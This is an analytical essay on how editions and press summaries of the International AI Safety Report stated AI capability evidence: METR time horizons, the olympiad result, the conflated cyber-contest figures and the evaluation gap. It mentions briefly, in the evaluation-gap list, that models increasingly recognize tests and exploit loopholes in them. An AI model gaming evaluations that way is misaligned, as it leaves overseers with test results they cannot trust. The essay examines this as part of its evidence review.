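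In their chapter on capabilities, Bengio and colleagues explain that the best systems succeed 50% of the time on tasks of just over two hours and 80% of the time on tasks of 25 minutes, which are METR's original figures for GPT-5. The list of key developments uses the 80% time horizon, while "multiple hours" fits only the 50% horizon, so both descriptions are correct.

| Where the statement appears | Task length | Success rate given |
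|---|---|---|
| October 2025 update | Over two hours | 50% |
| February 2026, key developments | About half an hour | None, only "reliably" |
| February 2026, chapter on capabilities | Just over two hours; 25 minutes | 50%; 80% |
| February 2026, technical supplement | 2.5 hours; 20 to 30 minutes | 50%; 80% |
| Press release | Multiple hours | None |

An agent that can do half-hour tasks is a tool for small jobs under close supervision, while one that can do tasks of several hours sounds like a junior colleague. On METR's figures, going from 25 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes takes about two and a half doublings, or 17 months at one doubling every seven months. Someone who read only the press release could think AI was more than a year further along than someone who read only the summary.

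Neither wording is ideal. "Reliably" overstates the performance of an agent that fails one task in five, and Bengio and colleagues write that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses. "Multiple hours" is worse because it is given without a success rate. The word "some" keeps the claim true, since a system that had solved a single three-hour task once would qualify. One sentence could have covered both: in August 2025, the best agent METR had tested was likely to complete four in five software tasks of about 25 minutes, but only half of those lasting a little over two hours.

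Later accounts left out even more detail. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by a British think tank, dropped the word "some" and described AI systems as able to complete software tasks "requiring multiple hours". The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* repeated the forecast that AI would complete tasks of several hours by 2027, but omitted the 80% reliability level specified in the full text. At 50% reliability, AI could already complete two-hour tasks when the newspaper printed the forecast.

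The technical supplement contains a different kind of mistake. It describes success rates as falling sharply beyond these limits, so that a model with a 50% success rate at 2.5 hours falls below 25% at four hours. METR's curve has only two unknowns, so the supplement's own figures are enough to check this. If success is 50% at 150 minutes and 80% at 25 minutes, then

β = ln 4 / (log₂ 150 − log₂ 25) ≈ 0.54.

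At 240 minutes the curve gives

P = 1 / (1 + e^(0.54 × 0.68)) ≈ 41%.

The success rate doesn't fall to 25% until tasks take about ten hours. The supplement's figure may come from raw results, but METR's original suite had too few tasks of that length to show a sharp drop. A policymaker who believed there was such a drop would expect four-hour jobs to be much safer from automation than METR's results suggest.

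### Which conditions did the gold medal keep?

The February summary reports in one line that "leading AI systems" achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. The chapters add that the systems solved five of the six problems under conditions like those of the competition, and name the systems as Google's Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased experimental model from OpenAI.

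Publicly available models had done far worse on the same exam when evaluators ran them without extra software, although the phrase "leading AI systems" suggests that an official could have used the winning systems that summer. The October update called the winners "general-purpose AI models", whereas one chapter of the February edition calls them "specialised for mathematical problem-solving". The February description fits Google's system better, because the company had given it extra training in mathematics.

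Neither description of the result mentions that official coordinators marked only Google's proofs. The report warns readers about company involvement by putting an asterisk on any reference that an AI company published and any preprint with at least half its authors from companies. This rule doesn't cover who produced the results in a source, so the October update's olympiad claim, which cites an article in *Nature*, has no asterisk even though part of the article's evidence was a score from marking that OpenAI had arranged itself.

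"Gold-medal performance" was a reasonable description despite the missing details, because both sets of proofs were public and competent readers found them convincing. More is lost elsewhere in the February edition, where leading systems "now perform at gold-medal level in mathematics competitions", though the evidence is one exam with five fairly easy problems.

### How two cyber contests became one

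In the February edition's chapter on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues write that an AI agent in "one premier cyber competition" found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They report that this placed it in the top 5% of over 400 teams, most of them human.

That result combines figures from two contests. The 77% comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, in which only AI systems competed. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes a two-year competition, won by Team Atlanta's system, to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The top 5% comes from AI vs. Humans, a capture-the-flag contest with about 400 teams.

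The 77% that the October update credits to "one AI system" is the combined result of all seven finalist systems, according to the ACTION AI Institute, a research group whose work supported one of the finalists. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* reports that the competitors together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. If 54 is 77% of the total, the organizers planted about 70 flaws, and 43 repairs come to 61%, the other percentage that the update credits to one system.

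The flaws are also correctly described in the body of the chapter as vulnerabilities "introduced by the competition organisers", but in the executive summary an agent finds 77% of "the vulnerabilities present in real software". Nobody could measure that percentage, because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. The organisers planted flaws so that they would know the total. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that were previously unknown, but these can't be converted into a percentage without a known total.

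A reader would conclude that a single agent can find three quarters of the vulnerabilities in ordinary software and beat nearly all human experts at it. The evidence was impressive without this exaggeration, since the systems had found only 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal a year earlier.

### "Jagged" performance and the evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues call AI performance "jagged" because leading systems can do some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones. Their examples of the simpler tasks include counting the objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. A pop-up advertisement can stop an agent from finishing a task on a website. In one study, models answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture correctly, but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

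Calling AI performance "jagged" helps readers avoid treating AI as if it had one level of ability. The term is less useful for tracking progress, because the report has no measure of jaggedness. If models stop failing at one simple task, a writer can always find another, so the statement that performance "remains jagged" could appear in every edition even as the failures become rarer and odder.

Results can be uneven without being jagged. In the cyber chapter's example, an AI system ranked in the top 3% of picoCTF, a contest for high school students, but solved nothing in the professional contest PlaidCTF. A talented beginner would perform the same way. The result would be jagged if the system had solved the professional challenges and failed the school ones.

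The "evaluation gap" is a more precise idea. Bengio and colleagues use it for the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how it performs in real use. They give several causes:

- Models may have trained on the test questions. The October update cites an analysis in which models' output matched SWE-bench Verified problems word for word by up to 35%, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks.
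- Tests cover narrow tasks in controlled settings, and may miss what makes real work difficult.
- Results depend on the exact prompt and examples, so evaluators can rarely prove that a model is unable to do something dangerous.
- Models increasingly recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them.

Test scores usually overstate how useful an agent will be at work, but they can understate what an attacker could do with it. According to the cyber chapter, outside groups have reportedly used better scaffolds to get better performance from some models than pre-release tests had shown. An employer should therefore adjust a score downward, while a security agency should adjust the same score upward.

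As with the evidence for progress, summaries of the evidence for the gap leave out study conditions. In October, Bengio and colleagues described METR's trial of AI coding tools as a small study in which AI made 16 experienced developers 19% slower, possibly because they knew their large codebases well. The February chapter reports that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, but omits the number of developers and their familiarity with the code. METR's second trial has since found weak evidence of a speedup.

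### The UN panel, joint testing and the UK's figures

The UN's own group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, covers a wider subject and has scientists from all five UN regions. It published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Only one of the report's seven areas is AI science and its likely course. The others include the economy, human rights and child safety.

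Bengio's team had narrowed its 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work. The two efforts are still linked, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa issued a joint message for the release of the UN document. Both efforts also describe the same difficulty, which the panel presents as policymakers needing scientific evidence that may become clear only when it is too late to act.

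The panel's central warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The tests of mathematics, hacking and coding measure only capabilities. A rising time horizon is evidence that capabilities are growing quickly, but it doesn't show whether safeguards are improving more slowly, and no one has a doubling time for safeguards to compare it with.

In a more technical joint exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a network of government institutes had testers from several countries, including Singapore, Japan and the UK, run AI agents on public benchmarks. Their main aim was to find problems in the testing method, not to rank the models. For example, one model used up its tokens on Cybench without making progress, which gives institutes a reason to read the records of failed runs before paying for a larger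 budget. The exercise doesn't produce a headline finding for ministers, but it makes it easier for one country to interpret another's results.

The UK's Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, differs from the other assessments in that AISI based it mostly on its own tests. It pairs short statements with charts of results over time. According to its summary, the best systems complete software tasks that would take a human expert "over an hour". That sentence gives no success rate, although the one beside it, on apprentice-level cyber tasks, gives 50%.

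Within about two months, documents that the UK government had published or helped to produce gave the length of software task that AI could complete as half an hour, over an hour, and multiple hours. None of these figures is wrong, because they are based on different success rates and sets of tasks, but a minister's adviser who found all three would need the full texts to work that out.

Because AISI runs its own tests, it can revise a figure as soon as it has new results, as it did two months later with its doubling time for cyber tasks. Writers who summarize other people's work have to wait for somebody to publish. But AISI's report covers only what AISI chose to test, while Bengio's team can compare results from METR, Epoch AI, DARPA and the companies.

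### How quickly did the February statements age?

The 2026 edition came out on 3 February but uses evidence published before December 2025, so some of its figures were already out of date. Its technical supplement gives GPT-5's score of about 25% on FrontierMath, but the best score had reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. The time horizon METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5 in January was more than twice the one in the report, and Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, was released in the same month as the report.

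| Statement in February 2026 | Position by December 2026 | Overtaken? |
|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds half the time on coding tasks of just over two hours | About a working week | Yes |
| Task length doubles about every seven months | Every 3.6 months, on METR's new suite | Yes, for recent models |
| AI will do tasks of several hours by 2027, at 80% reliability | Probably seven to ten hours already | Yes, it came early |
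| Experts' median forecast is 75% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030 | 94% on the benchmark by September, after corrections to its answers | Yes |
| AI can't solve mathematics problems that need novel insight | AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP | Yes |
| AI can't carry out cyberattacks autonomously | Agents took over AISI's hardest simulated network without help | In simulation |
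| AI can't carry out projects of several days independently | Agents complete some week-long test tasks, but often fail at half-day tasks inside OpenAI | Partly |
| Benchmarks often fail to predict performance in real use | OpenAI's internal success rates are well below METR's | No |

The seven to ten hours is a rough conversion from METR's 50% horizon, not a measurement.

The statements about what AI cannot do held up least well. Bengio and colleagues had presented several of these limits as points on which "most experts agree", but the one about novel insight in mathematics held only until May, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Such statements need dates even more than statements about what AI can do, because a single success is enough to refute a claimed limit.

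The February edition noted that nobody had reported a fully autonomous, start-to-finish cyberattack in the real world. The closest case was an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work. AISI's test results don't contradict that, because the networks were simulated. But they did overturn Bengio and colleagues' explanation that agents couldn't reliably get through long, multi-stage attacks because they lost track of what they were doing and couldn't recover from simple errors. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had got through AISI's hardest network on every attempt.

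Some governments have acted before the next summary was published. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. Such decisions depend on tests of a particular model in the weeks around its release, which an annual document could not supply.

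### What can key updates fix?

More frequent updates would keep the figures more accurate. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the best horizon grows tenfold in a year, so a figure that was correct on publication day would be a tenth of the actual value when the next annual edition appeared. With an update every four months, it would be about half the actual value. Figures would still be out of date at publication, because the horizon would grow by nearly half in the two months between the cutoff for evidence and publication.

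Even if Bengio's team had published an update every month in the summer of 2026, they would have had no good time-horizon estimate for the strongest models, because METR didn't release its new task suite until November.

Updates can also spread mistakes faster. The mistaken claim that one AI system had found 77% of the planted flaws appeared in the October update. It appeared again four months later in the full edition, despite a much longer review, with an added reference to 400 mostly human teams. Someone checking the claim against DARPA's results would have caught the error, but publishing more editions would not have helped.
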